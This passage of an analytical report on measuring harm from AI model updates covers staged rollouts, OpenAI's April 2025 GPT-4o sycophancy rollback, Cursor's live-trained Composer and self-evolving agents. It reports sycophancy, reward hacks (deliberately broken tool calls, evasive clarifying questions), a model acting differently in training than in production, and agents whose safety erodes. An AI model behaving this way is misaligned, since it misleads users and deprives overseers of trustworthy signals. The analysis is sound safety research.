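Updates can also harm people outside the test group, such as the person who receives a cruel message or the owner of a system that an agent damages. Nobody counts these people if they aren't users, and if they are in the control group, harm there rises too and the difference between the groups shrinks. An update that spreads misinformation evenly to everyone would look harmless in the comparison. Li and colleagues assume that one user's version doesn't affect another user. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026)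 drops that assumption and tests methods for keeping a guardrail within its limit, including one that can decline to choose an update. For AI systems, assigning whole workplaces or regions to one version partly fixes the problem, but it leaves fewer independent groups to compare.

### Testing on people who haven't agreed

Companies rarely ask users before including them in a rollout. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), which tested a learning system for fighting abuse on social networks, relied on the networks' agreement instead of asking users, which is called "proxy consent". The paper argues that asking would have required a lot of engineering, that people might behave differently if they knew about the study, and that those who agreed might not be typical. It also notes that several studies of millions of users don't discuss consent.

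These obstacles make good measurement harder, but they don't show that users would agree. A company that wants to release an update is also a poor stand-in for the people it might hurt.

*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines a case that caused much more anger, in which researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people debate their opinions. Some accounts posed as professionals or as people with experience of trauma. The researchers stopped after moderators, users and Reddit's administrators objected. The paper argues that such experiments can harm a community as a whole, and that individual consent doesn't address this harm.

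Staged rollouts harm fewer people than releasing an update to everyone at once, which is the best argument for them. But the developer can also keep the old version. People in the test group take a risk that mostly benefits later users, and a randomly chosen group includes children and people in crisis unless the developer excludes them.

For minor and reversible faults, a general notice and an easy way to opt out seem enough. A developer with specific reason to expect severe harm should first use shadow running and then informed adult volunteers, even though volunteers are less typical and the results will be less precise. It should also set the stopping rule before the test begins and, after a rollback, tell the people who had the faulty version. Otherwise someone who acted on that version's bad advice may never learn that the developer withdrew it.

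## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on a small number of users. The results were good, and OpenAI released the update to everyone but withdrew it within a week. The update made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. OpenAI spent the next two days watching usage and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

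### How the model became more agreeable

OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that the model endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

OpenAI updates its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, and training makes the replies that score well on several reward signals more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

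A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while two new signals each give the frank reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If only one new signal is added, with 20 per cent of the weight, the frank reply still scores higher, 0.58 to 0.50. If both are added, with 20 per cent each, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.60 to 0.56, so testing each signal alone would not reveal the problem.

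In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. People rate a reply seconds after reading it, long before they know whether the advice was good.

### Why four checks did not stop the release

OpenAI had four kinds of check for a new version:

1. **Offline evaluations** run the model on fixed sets of questions covering maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but OpenAI later concluded that the tests were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.
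2. **Safety evaluations** mostly looked for direct harm by a malicious user, along with answers to high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. They were a poor fit for sycophancy, where the user has no bad intentions and is the person at risk. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress, and a bad result did not directly block a release.
3. **Expert testing** meant that experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it felt. Some of them reported that its behaviour seemed slightly off.
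4. **Small A/B tests** compared versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Users appeared to like the new version.

None of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

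OpenAI released the update because its metrics were good, even though a few experts were uneasy about it, and later described this as the wrong decision. The programmer Willison (2025), in a blog post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers it the biggest mistake.

OpenAI should have trusted the A/B test less, because it measured whether users liked the replies, which training had already rewarded. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery will do well in both training and the test.

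*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined user discussions and found positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour in about 10 per cent of them, while only about 1.3 per cent raised a loss of trust. ChatGPT's praise had convinced one user that a project would succeed, and the user later felt foolish for believing it. A thumbs-up from that user at the time would have counted in the model's favour. The study probably understates the problem, since people who never notice that a chatbot is flattering them have no reason to discuss it.

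### What the New York Times reported about version HH

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in the *New York Times* in November 2025, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers created many candidate versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH stood out in A/B tests. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

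OpenAI confirmed in its own posts that users liked the new version, that A/B tests measured usage patterns and that some experts had doubts. The posts don't include the name HH or any return rates, so the four employees are the only source for the claim that people came back more often.

The accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If this account is right, OpenAI overruled a warning about the fault that led to the rollback, which is worse than overruling a vague feeling.

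Another reason to doubt return rates as a sign of safety is that heavy use may accompany poor wellbeing. In autumn 2024, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more, but a rise in daily use could still be a bad sign. An OpenAI spokesperson told the reporters that the company tracks whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful.

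### Trying to count the harm

The extra harm from the update is:

extra harm = exposure × (harm rate of the new version − harm rate of the old version)

Exposure to the update was roughly 290 million to 2 billion user-days. If the days of rollout and rollback count as half a day each, the update was in full use for about four days. For about three of them, OpenAI had not yet changed the system prompt. OpenAI put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, which would be about 71 million a day if each person used it on only one day a week, or 500 million a day if everyone used it daily. Both ends of the range are somewhat high because some people had chosen other models.

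Nobody has published the harm rates. The table shows what the total would be for three invented values of the difference:

| Extra serious harms per million user-days | Total, at 71 million users a day | Total, at 500 million users a day |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 3 | 20 |
| 1 | 290 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 29,000 | 200,000 |

Uncertainty about exposure changes the answer by a factor of seven, while uncertainty about the harm rate changes it by a factor of 10,000 in this table. Nothing published rules out harm rates outside the table's range.

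Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't be used to calculate the rate of harm, because the reporters found them by investigation and the true number could be much higher. The reporters also don't attribute the cases to the four days when HH was deployed. One of those who died, the teenager Adam Raine, had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before the update.

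The old version is also a poor baseline. According to the same investigation, OpenAI went back to a version from late March called GG, which was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly acknowledged this fault in the last couple of updates. OpenAI chose GG over an earlier version to keep improvements in maths, science and coding. Comparing HH with GG would count only the additional harm from HH. Comparing it with a model that wasn't sycophantic would lengthen the period of exposure from four days to about 19 weeks, from late March until at least August, when GPT-5 became the default.

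### Whether OpenAI's later estimates fill the gap

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, about 0.07 per cent of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent show explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent show possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If the same shares had applied to 500 million people in April, they would have amounted to 350,000, 750,000 and 750,000 people.

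Adding the three shares would overcount, because some people show more than one sign. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* gives a figure of about three million people a week, which is roughly the sum of the three shares applied to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users that autumn.

The estimates help to show how many vulnerable people a faulty update might reach, but not how many it harmed. One reason is that a person in crisis may have been in the same state before opening ChatGPT, and the model may have helped them. Another is that OpenAI made the estimates after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, with no matching figures for April. OpenAI also warned that its methods would keep changing, so later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones.

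OpenAI also published direct comparisons in which clinicians judged models' replies to difficult conversations. The clinicians found that the new GPT-5 gave 39 per cent fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o on severe mental health symptoms, 52 per cent fewer on self-harm and 42 per cent fewer on emotional reliance. These comparisons are closer to what we need to count harm, but OpenAI chose the conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the results don't give a rate for ordinary use. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

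OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) comes closest to the missing comparison. In early A/B tests, OpenAI graded a random sample of replies from GPT-5's main chat model and the latest GPT-4o. Sycophancy was less common with GPT-5, by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users. GPT-4o was therefore still sycophantic three to four times as often as its successor, months after the rollback. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, and a sycophantic reply is not necessarily harmful.

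If OpenAI has kept the conversations from April 2025, it could still make a better estimate by applying its later grading methods to samples from HH and from GG. Conversations from the small A/B test would be especially useful because the test assigned users at random. Even a finding of no difference would be valuable if OpenAI published the number of conversations it was based on.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has done since

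After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to expert testing, consider an opt-in trial phase, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

OpenAI began to keep some of these promises within months. GPT-5's system card included sycophancy results from both fixed tests and live use. When OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" in August 2025, it announced the change and reported that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to the notice quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its community forum. With *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers a 3 October update to the default model, OpenAI was publishing safety results for an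 update as well as for new models. It also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future releases.

OpenAI has since gone further and published forecasts of harm per exposure. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the simulation method of Williams and colleagues to predict how often the new model will break content rules in real conversations, compared with GPT-5.5. It predicts that disallowed replies about mental health will fall from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent of turns and that disallowed sexual content will rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent. A similar comparison for sycophancy before 24 April 2025 might have prevented the incident, though it would have missed harm that builds up over a long conversation.

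The evidence from August 2026 is less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the report on an update to ChatGPT's default models, gives results for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm but has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may have tested for sycophancy without publishing the result, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

The same report describes a conflict between tests much like the one in April 2025. In long, deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7 per cent with the June version to 90.1 per cent with the new GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of unacceptable replies tripled. The May version had done worse than either. OpenAI released the new model anyway because live experiments had shown no increase in undesirable replies, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

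This decision rested on better evidence than the one in April 2025, because the live test looked for bad replies as well as user satisfaction. But OpenAI did not report how many conversations it checked or how large an increase it could have detected. OpenAI has also shown that it will hold a model back. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in September 2026 the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns.

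GPT-4o remained available long after GPT-5 arrived. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Fortune* that OpenAI planned to retire it on 13 February 2026, when 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still used it daily, and that some of them protested. OpenAI had found the model hard to withdraw because users were attached to it, partly for the agreeable manner that had caused concern.

Outsiders still can't check most of this. OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that the best evidence about a model's behaviour comes from private conversations that often only the developer holds. Williams and colleagues tried replacing these conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That would be accurate enough to detect a large increase in a common fault, but not a small one.

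Courts and investigators may obtain more evidence, including the A/B results that OpenAI has not published. In June 2026, 42 states demanded records from OpenAI on sycophancy and on how it keeps users engaged, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. In October, eight state attorneys general sued the company. They allege that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and dependency, and they cite sycophancy as evidence, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

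### Was the exposure avoidable?

The process arguably worked. OpenAI noticed the problem in two days, changed the system prompt that night and had restored the earlier version by about the fifth day. It then published an unusually frank explanation, which Willison compared to a good report on a service outage. No set of tests will catch every fault, so a company that updates its models needs to be able to reverse a mistake quickly.

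However, the rollback depended on people noticing the fault and disliking it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's most vocal users complained straight away about absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. A person whose delusion the chatbot confirms is in much more danger than someone who asks a joke question, and is much less likely to complain. At that time OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so a less obvious form of sycophancy, such as that of the version it restored, could last far longer.

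The fast rollout also made the exposure larger than necessary. If OpenAI had kept the update at 1 per cent of users for the same four days, exposure would have been between 3 and 20 million user-days instead of 290 million to 2 billion. But a slower rollout might not have revealed the fault if OpenAI had continued to judge the update by user approval. The small A/B test had already reached real users and had only made the company more confident.

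A direct test for sycophancy would have been more useful, and a small one could have been enough. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In a 2026 passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 9 per cent of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance, and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. If the rate started at 9 per cent, grading about 200 such conversations from each group in the A/B test would give a good chance of detecting a doubling.

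OpenAI had reason to test for sycophancy before the release, even though a company can't test for every fault it might later regret. It had already named sycophancy as something to avoid, and its own testers had reported that something was wrong, so this criticism isn't only hindsight. Spending a week grading conversations would have delayed what OpenAI expected to be a fairly subtle improvement. Instead, it exposed hundreds of millions of people to a fault whose effects it had no way of measuring.

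## Cursor's coding model, retrained on its users every few hours

The GPT-4o update was a single version that stayed in full use for about four days. In that time, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, could replace its model 19 times. The model, Composer, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code at a programmer's request. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how the company trained Composer on users' reactions and released a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. The data science site Daily Dose of DS dates their account to March 2026.

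*Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and that the editor became Grok Build at the end of November. By then the models menu on Cursor's home page listed Grok but not Composer, so the five-hour loop may no longer be running. Users' work still shapes newer models, though. Cursor reports that the training data for Grok 4.5 included trillions of tokens (fragments of text) from real sessions between developers and agents.

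### From a user's reaction to new weights

Cursor first used live training on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If p is the probability that the user will accept, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

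0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab therefore gains from a suggestion only when the user is more than 25 per cent likely to accept it. After this training, Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. The number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so users benefited by seeing fewer suggestions they didn't want.

Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next update. Cursor worked this fast because the training method needs examples of the current model's behaviour. Each update makes the existing examples out of date, so Cursor has to release the new model to collect more.

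Composer's loop applied the same idea to longer tasks:

1. Cursor served the current checkpoint to people using Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.
2. Software in the editor recorded how they responded, and Cursor collected billions of tokens from their sessions.
3. Cursor turned the responses into rewards, based on signs such as whether a user kept an edit or complained about it.
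4. It calculated how to adjust all the model's weights and updated them.
5. It ran the new checkpoint through a set of tests to look for significant regressions.
6. If the results were good, it released the checkpoint and the cycle began again.

Cursor also trains its models in simulated coding environments, but it finds programmers much harder to simulate than their computers. Learning from real users avoids that problem. The five-hour cycle keeps the data fresh, which reduces the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps, but it also leaves little time to test each version.

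The tests in step 5 mostly measure quality. They include CursorBench, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a set of tasks from the company's own engineering work. Other tests check whether a model interprets vague requests correctly, follows instructions, handles interruptions and leaves code alone when the user only asked a question. None of the tests counts harms such as deleted files, leaked passwords or security holes. A small set of tests can also miss rare faults, as in the example of assistant A.

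### What the A/B tests measured

Cursor used A/B tests to measure the effect of live training on Composer 1.5, and reported three improvements:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---:|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

None of these metrics measures harm. An edit with a security hole stays in the codebase until somebody notices the hole, so it counts as a success. A user who gives up and leaves doesn't send a dissatisfied follow-up. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the length of the tests or the margins of error.

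The share of edits that users keep can rise because a model avoids risky edits. Suppose a model makes 80 easy edits, of which users keep 90 per cent, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep 40 per cent. Users keep 80 of the 100 edits. If the model stops attempting half of the risky edits, users keep 76 out of 90. The share rises to 84 per cent, although users keep four fewer edits. Composer did at one point learn to avoid risky edits, but the published figures don't show whether this contributed to the gain.

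### Two reward hacks in production

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the designer wanted. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases that arose while Composer was learning from real users.

In one case, Composer exploited a gap in the training data. It has to issue a tool call in a valid format to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to issue broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because those examples never received a negative reward.

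Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. On a task with a 20 per cent chance of success, a real attempt has an expected reward of −0.6, while a broken call has no effect on training. Training makes real attempts at such tasks less likely, so broken calls become more common. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. In this example, a broken call would earn −1, so a real attempt would be the better choice.

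Jackson and colleagues don't explain how Cursor discovered the broken calls, how long they lasted or how many users they affected. People with hard tasks would have waited for steps that could not work, and some would have lost the chance of a successful attempt.

In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Such questions are sometimes appropriate, which makes the fault harder to recognise. Nothing in the reward function counteracted the decline in edits, so the editing rate would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

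The simplified Tab reward helps explain the mistake. When Tab shows nothing, the user loses little, so a reward of 0 is reasonable. But a programmer who asks an agent for an edit and gets an unnecessary question has lost time, and a reward of 0 ignores that loss. A test for over-eager editing, like the one in the Composer 2 report, would not have revealed the fault, because a model that rarely edits does well on it.

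For most users, the harm from both hacks was probably wasted time, which is minor compared with the harms in the GPT-4o case. Cursor could have estimated this harm by comparing the model's failed calls and unnecessary questions with those of a frozen copy over the same period.

### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulator, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want working code, so their reactions expose the cheating, and developers can treat each attempted hack as a bug report.

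This is true when the person affected notices the problem quickly, dislikes it and reacts in a way that Cursor records. Code that crashes the first time it runs is a good example, since users typically gave feedback within an hour of an edit.

Live use can also reveal behaviour that simulations miss. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and behaves differently in training than in production. This is a good reason to monitor a model in real use, but a company can do that without training it on users.

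Cursor's own examples don't support the argument well. Users probably disliked the broken tool calls, but Cursor had discarded those examples, so their dislike didn't affect training. For the clarifying questions, Cursor credits its monitoring and doesn't mention complaints. The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, but a reward hack is possible only where it doesn't.

Developers can catch cheating in simulators too. While training a later model, Composer 2.5, Cursor gave it simulated tasks that involved rebuilding deleted features. In one task, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found both workarounds with AI monitoring tools, without needing users to expose them.

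Users give no useful warning when they like the harmful behaviour, as many did with GPT-4o's flattery. A coding agent might please its user by deleting a failing test and reporting that everything now passes. Users also can't react to harm they can't see. If someone discovers a security hole six weeks after the edit that caused it, Cursor could have released about 200 newer versions by then, and it would already have rewarded the edit because the user kept it. Other victims, such as customers whose data leaks, may not use Cursor, so they can't give feedback.

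Cursor expects future agents to work for hours before returning to the user, who will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. This feedback should be clearer, but users will still give it before most hidden faults appear.

### The argument that learning should never stop

In their June 2026 position paper, Behdin and colleagues present Tab as a success that other developers should learn from. They are concerned with what they call "measurable deployment", in which a system can't reach the best possible policy but still receives a reward signal that it can trust. Any policy it settles on could then be better, so they conclude that the best system never stops learning. They identify four sources of change that make continued learning necessary:

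- The system's own actions change its surroundings. When Lyft's algorithm sends a driver across town, for example, it alters which matches are possible next.
- The surroundings also change for other reasons, such as the seasons, worn parts or shifts in the market.
- People change the system's goals, for instance when they adopt a new law or safety rule.
- The system meets situations that its training didn't include. Some are rare disasters that it may wrongly treat as impossible.

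One objection is that a fixed system is safer because its developer can test it thoroughly and catalogue its failures. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed system can become unsafe, and that relying on people to intervene brings its own risks. But these points don't show that updating every few hours is safer than updating occasionally with longer tests in between, which also lets a system respond to change.

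Behdin and colleagues say the goal is to make adaptation safer than stagnation. This is a sensible standard, but most of their evidence concerns other benefits. They cite the acceptance rate for Tab, and more than $30 million in extra annual revenue and better pickup times for Lyft. Lyft checked safety before its global rollout by alternating between the old and new policies, but the paper gives no harm figures from those tests.

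They also limit their argument to cases with a trustworthy reward signal, and acknowledge that signals can arrive late or not at all. Reports of harm often arrive late or never, so a coding service may measure usefulness well but safety poorly. If it never stops learning, it will keep improving on what its developer measures, while harm could rise unnoticed.

Live learning may also spread to services that have no explicit reward. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) have a model write down lessons from its past sessions, then train it to act as if it had those lessons in front of it. Its success rate on two text games rose from round to round. They also checked whether the model could still follow instructions in other tasks. The method has no reward or cost that could record harm, so a real service would also need to measure harm separately.

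### A safety record for versions that last five hours

Behdin and colleagues advise developers to treat checkpoints as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts". This may suit training, but nobody can trace harm to its source without exact versions. A log should record when each checkpoint was in use, how many requests it handled, which data and reward function produced it, and its test results. It should also identify the surrounding software, which affects what an agent does. Cursor already uses fixed versions of its editor and backend when it evaluates a model. Each response needs a version label too, because the checkpoint may change during a long task.

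A developer that keeps old checkpoints can find out when a fault began. Suppose someone reports a fault 200 versions after it began. Engineers can replay the request on the middle version, then on the middle of whichever half contains the start of the fault, and so on. About eight rounds are enough if the fault persisted once it appeared, although each round may need several attempts because the model's replies vary. Storage shouldn't be a serious obstacle. When Cursor trained Composer 2, which has about a trillion weights, the changes from each training step compressed to a few gigabytes.

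Measuring how much harm each version does is harder. Suppose a version handles a million requests in its five hours of use and causes harm once in 100,000 requests, or about 10 times. By the formula in the section on staged rollouts, detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 1.9 million requests in each group, and Cursor would have replaced the version before it handled that many.

If 5 per cent of users stay on a frozen copy, that copy receives about 1.7 million requests a week and the changing versions receive 32 million. Combining the changing versions' results usually gives enough data to detect a doubling of harm that lasts all week. Over longer periods, the frozen copy can also reveal small losses that add up over many updates. But one bad version would be hard to detect in the weekly total, since doubling its harm would add only about 10 cases to an expected 320. To judge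 versions individually, the developer would have to keep each one in use for longer, which slows learning. Cursor's idea of tailoring Composer to particular organisations would make the problem worse by dividing its users among more versions.

Late reports also make new versions look safer than they are. Suppose people report half of all harms within a week and 90 per cent within two months. A two-month-old version with 9 reports has probably caused about 10 harms, and a week-old version with 6 reports about 12. If both were used the same amount, the newer one is probably worse despite having fewer reports. A developer can estimate these percentages from older versions, but they don't cover harms that nobody reports. To find those, it could check a random sample of the edits users kept for security holes several weeks later.

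Reporting delays also affect which version a developer should fall back on. Behdin and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback policy in case a learning system behaves unexpectedly. The version from five hours earlier is a poor choice because it may have the same fault, and few reports about it will have arrived. A version from two months earlier may be less capable, but the developer will know much more about the harm it does.

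## Agents that rewrite their own memory, tools and weights

Composer changed only when Cursor released a new checkpoint, so everyone on that checkpoint used the same model. A self-evolving agent changes while it works. After a task, it may write itself a note, save a procedure as a reusable skill or train its own weights. Two identical copies can behave differently a month later because they have worked for different people.

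Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the word "misevolution" for cases where this process leads to unintended and harmful behaviour. They describe an agent as having four parts that can change: its language model, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). If θ stands for all four together, the update after a task is:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

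Here τ is the record of what the agent saw and did, r is the feedback it received, and f is the rule that turns τ and r into changes. The agent starts the next task from θ′.

For example, a customer demands a refund that a shop's policy doesn't allow. The service agent pays it, and the customer leaves a top rating. The conversation is τ and the rating is r. The rule f might then add a note to the agent's memory that refunds lead to high ratings, and the agent may start offering refunds to people who never asked for one.

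The designer of such an agent usually wants the f that makes it most useful over many tasks:

maximise over f: Σ u(τᵢ, rᵢ)

Unlike the constrained problem in the first section, this one has no cost or threshold. A justified refund and an unjustified one count the same if they earn the same rating. Composer's reward hacking came from a similar gap between the reward and what users needed.

### Tests before and after the change

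The simplest way to measure misevolution is to test an agent, let it change and test it again. Shao and colleagues did this with SE-Agent, a coding agent running on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a set of software problems for three rounds and wrote down what it had learned as strategies, while its weights stayed the same. The researchers then asked it to write malicious code, with and without those strategies in its context.

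They ran a similar test on a different agent, whose workflow an algorithm had optimised for coding tasks over 20 rounds. The results were:

| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Successful attacks before | Successful attacks after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

In the memory test, refusals fell by 45 percentage points but successful attacks rose by 20. A quarter of the requests now ended in neither a refusal nor a successful attack. Measuring harm by the drop in refusals would therefore overstate the increase by more than a factor of two. The failed attempts still matter, because a more capable agent might succeed at them.

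The new workflow, which looked harmless, made three attempts at each problem and then selected one. The selection step could favour the most detailed answer, which may be the most dangerous one when the request is malicious.

Some of the paper's most striking figures lack a baseline. Eight models each created a tool for one task and then reused it in a second task where security mattered. On average, 65.5 per cent of these runs were unsafe. This shows that agents often build or use tools insecurely, but not that reuse made them less safe, because the paper has no comparison runs in which agents started the second task from scratch.

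An agent can become less safe even after practising only on harmless tasks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models memories of such tasks and tested them on three safety benchmarks. The attack success rate rose in all 21 comparisons. GPT-4o's rate on web-browsing tasks rose from 37 to 50 per cent.

Their explanation is that an agent mostly learns from memories of completed tasks how to carry on, and seldom when to stop. They also tested whether the longer prompt caused the increase. In a version of the experiment where memory kept growing, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37 to 51 per cent. When they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38 per cent, so the content of the memories caused most of the increase.

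The same study found that memories of refusing harmful requests limited the increase, but agents with these memories completed fewer harmless tasks. Shao and colleagues instead told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently. Its attack success rate fell from 20.6 to 13.1 per cent, still far above the original 0.6 per cent.

Two tests can't show when an agent became unsafe or how long it has had to do harm.

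### Tests at regular intervals

Shao and colleagues also tested agents repeatedly as they changed. In one experiment, two models trained themselves for 200 steps on coding problems they had generated. The researchers tested them every 10 steps with requests for harmful content, and the share of safe replies declined gradually. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores, which shows the overall trend well but would make a sudden drop look gradual.

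In the other experiment, a customer-service agent built up memories over 100 rounds of simulated conversations. Its behaviour was stable until a test at round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, this happened because the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and then begun to associate refunds with good ratings.

The logs make this explanation convincing, but the scores alone would be weak evidence that the agent had been safe until then. Each test had only 10 questions, and an agent that fails 10 per cent of the time would pass all of them in about 35 per cent of tests. At 95 per cent confidence, a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26 per cent.

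Zhao and colleagues found a third pattern in simulated household tasks, which they interrupted for testing every 20 steps. Attack success rose sharply at the start, then levelled off above its starting rate. In a run like this, averaging the first and last scores would understate the harm, because the agent spends most of its time at the higher rate.

### Whether noise could explain the 800-step result

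In Zhao and colleagues' longest run, which lasted more than 800 steps, an agent based on Qwen3-32B worked on harmless web tasks and kept adding to its memory. Its attack success rate on a separate safety benchmark rose from about 52 to just over 55 per cent. The researchers conclude that the decline in safety is not random, because the rate never returned to its starting level.

Chance could plausibly explain the rise. The benchmark has 657 web cases, so a rise of three percentage points is about 20 cases. If the first and last tests had used separate samples of 657, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 28 per cent of the time.

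Testing the same cases twice removes some of this noise, but not all, because the researchers used a setting that makes the model's replies partly random. The strength of the evidence depends on how many cases had a different outcome the second time:

| Cases with a different outcome | Became unsafe | Became safe | Chance of a split this uneven without any real change |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 66 | 43 | 23 | 2% |
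| 197 | 108 | 89 | 20% |

The paper reports the rates but not these counts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agent set-ups ten times each on a set of software tasks. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs of the same set-up, so a three-point rise is within that range. Some variation remained even with the randomness setting at zero.

The later tests in the 800-step run all use the same first test as their baseline, so they add less evidence than they seem to. If that first score happened to be low, the later scores would look like a lasting increase.

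Noise could therefore plausibly explain the three-point rise, but not the wider pattern. Random variation would have lowered attack success in some of the 21 before-and-after comparisons, but it rose in all of them, several times by more than 10 points. It is still uncertain whether safety keeps getting worse over hundreds of steps. Repeating the first and last tests ten times each would help a lot. If single scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between the two averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and chance would rarely produce a three-point gap. The researchers would also need to repeat the 800 steps, since another run might lead to different memories.

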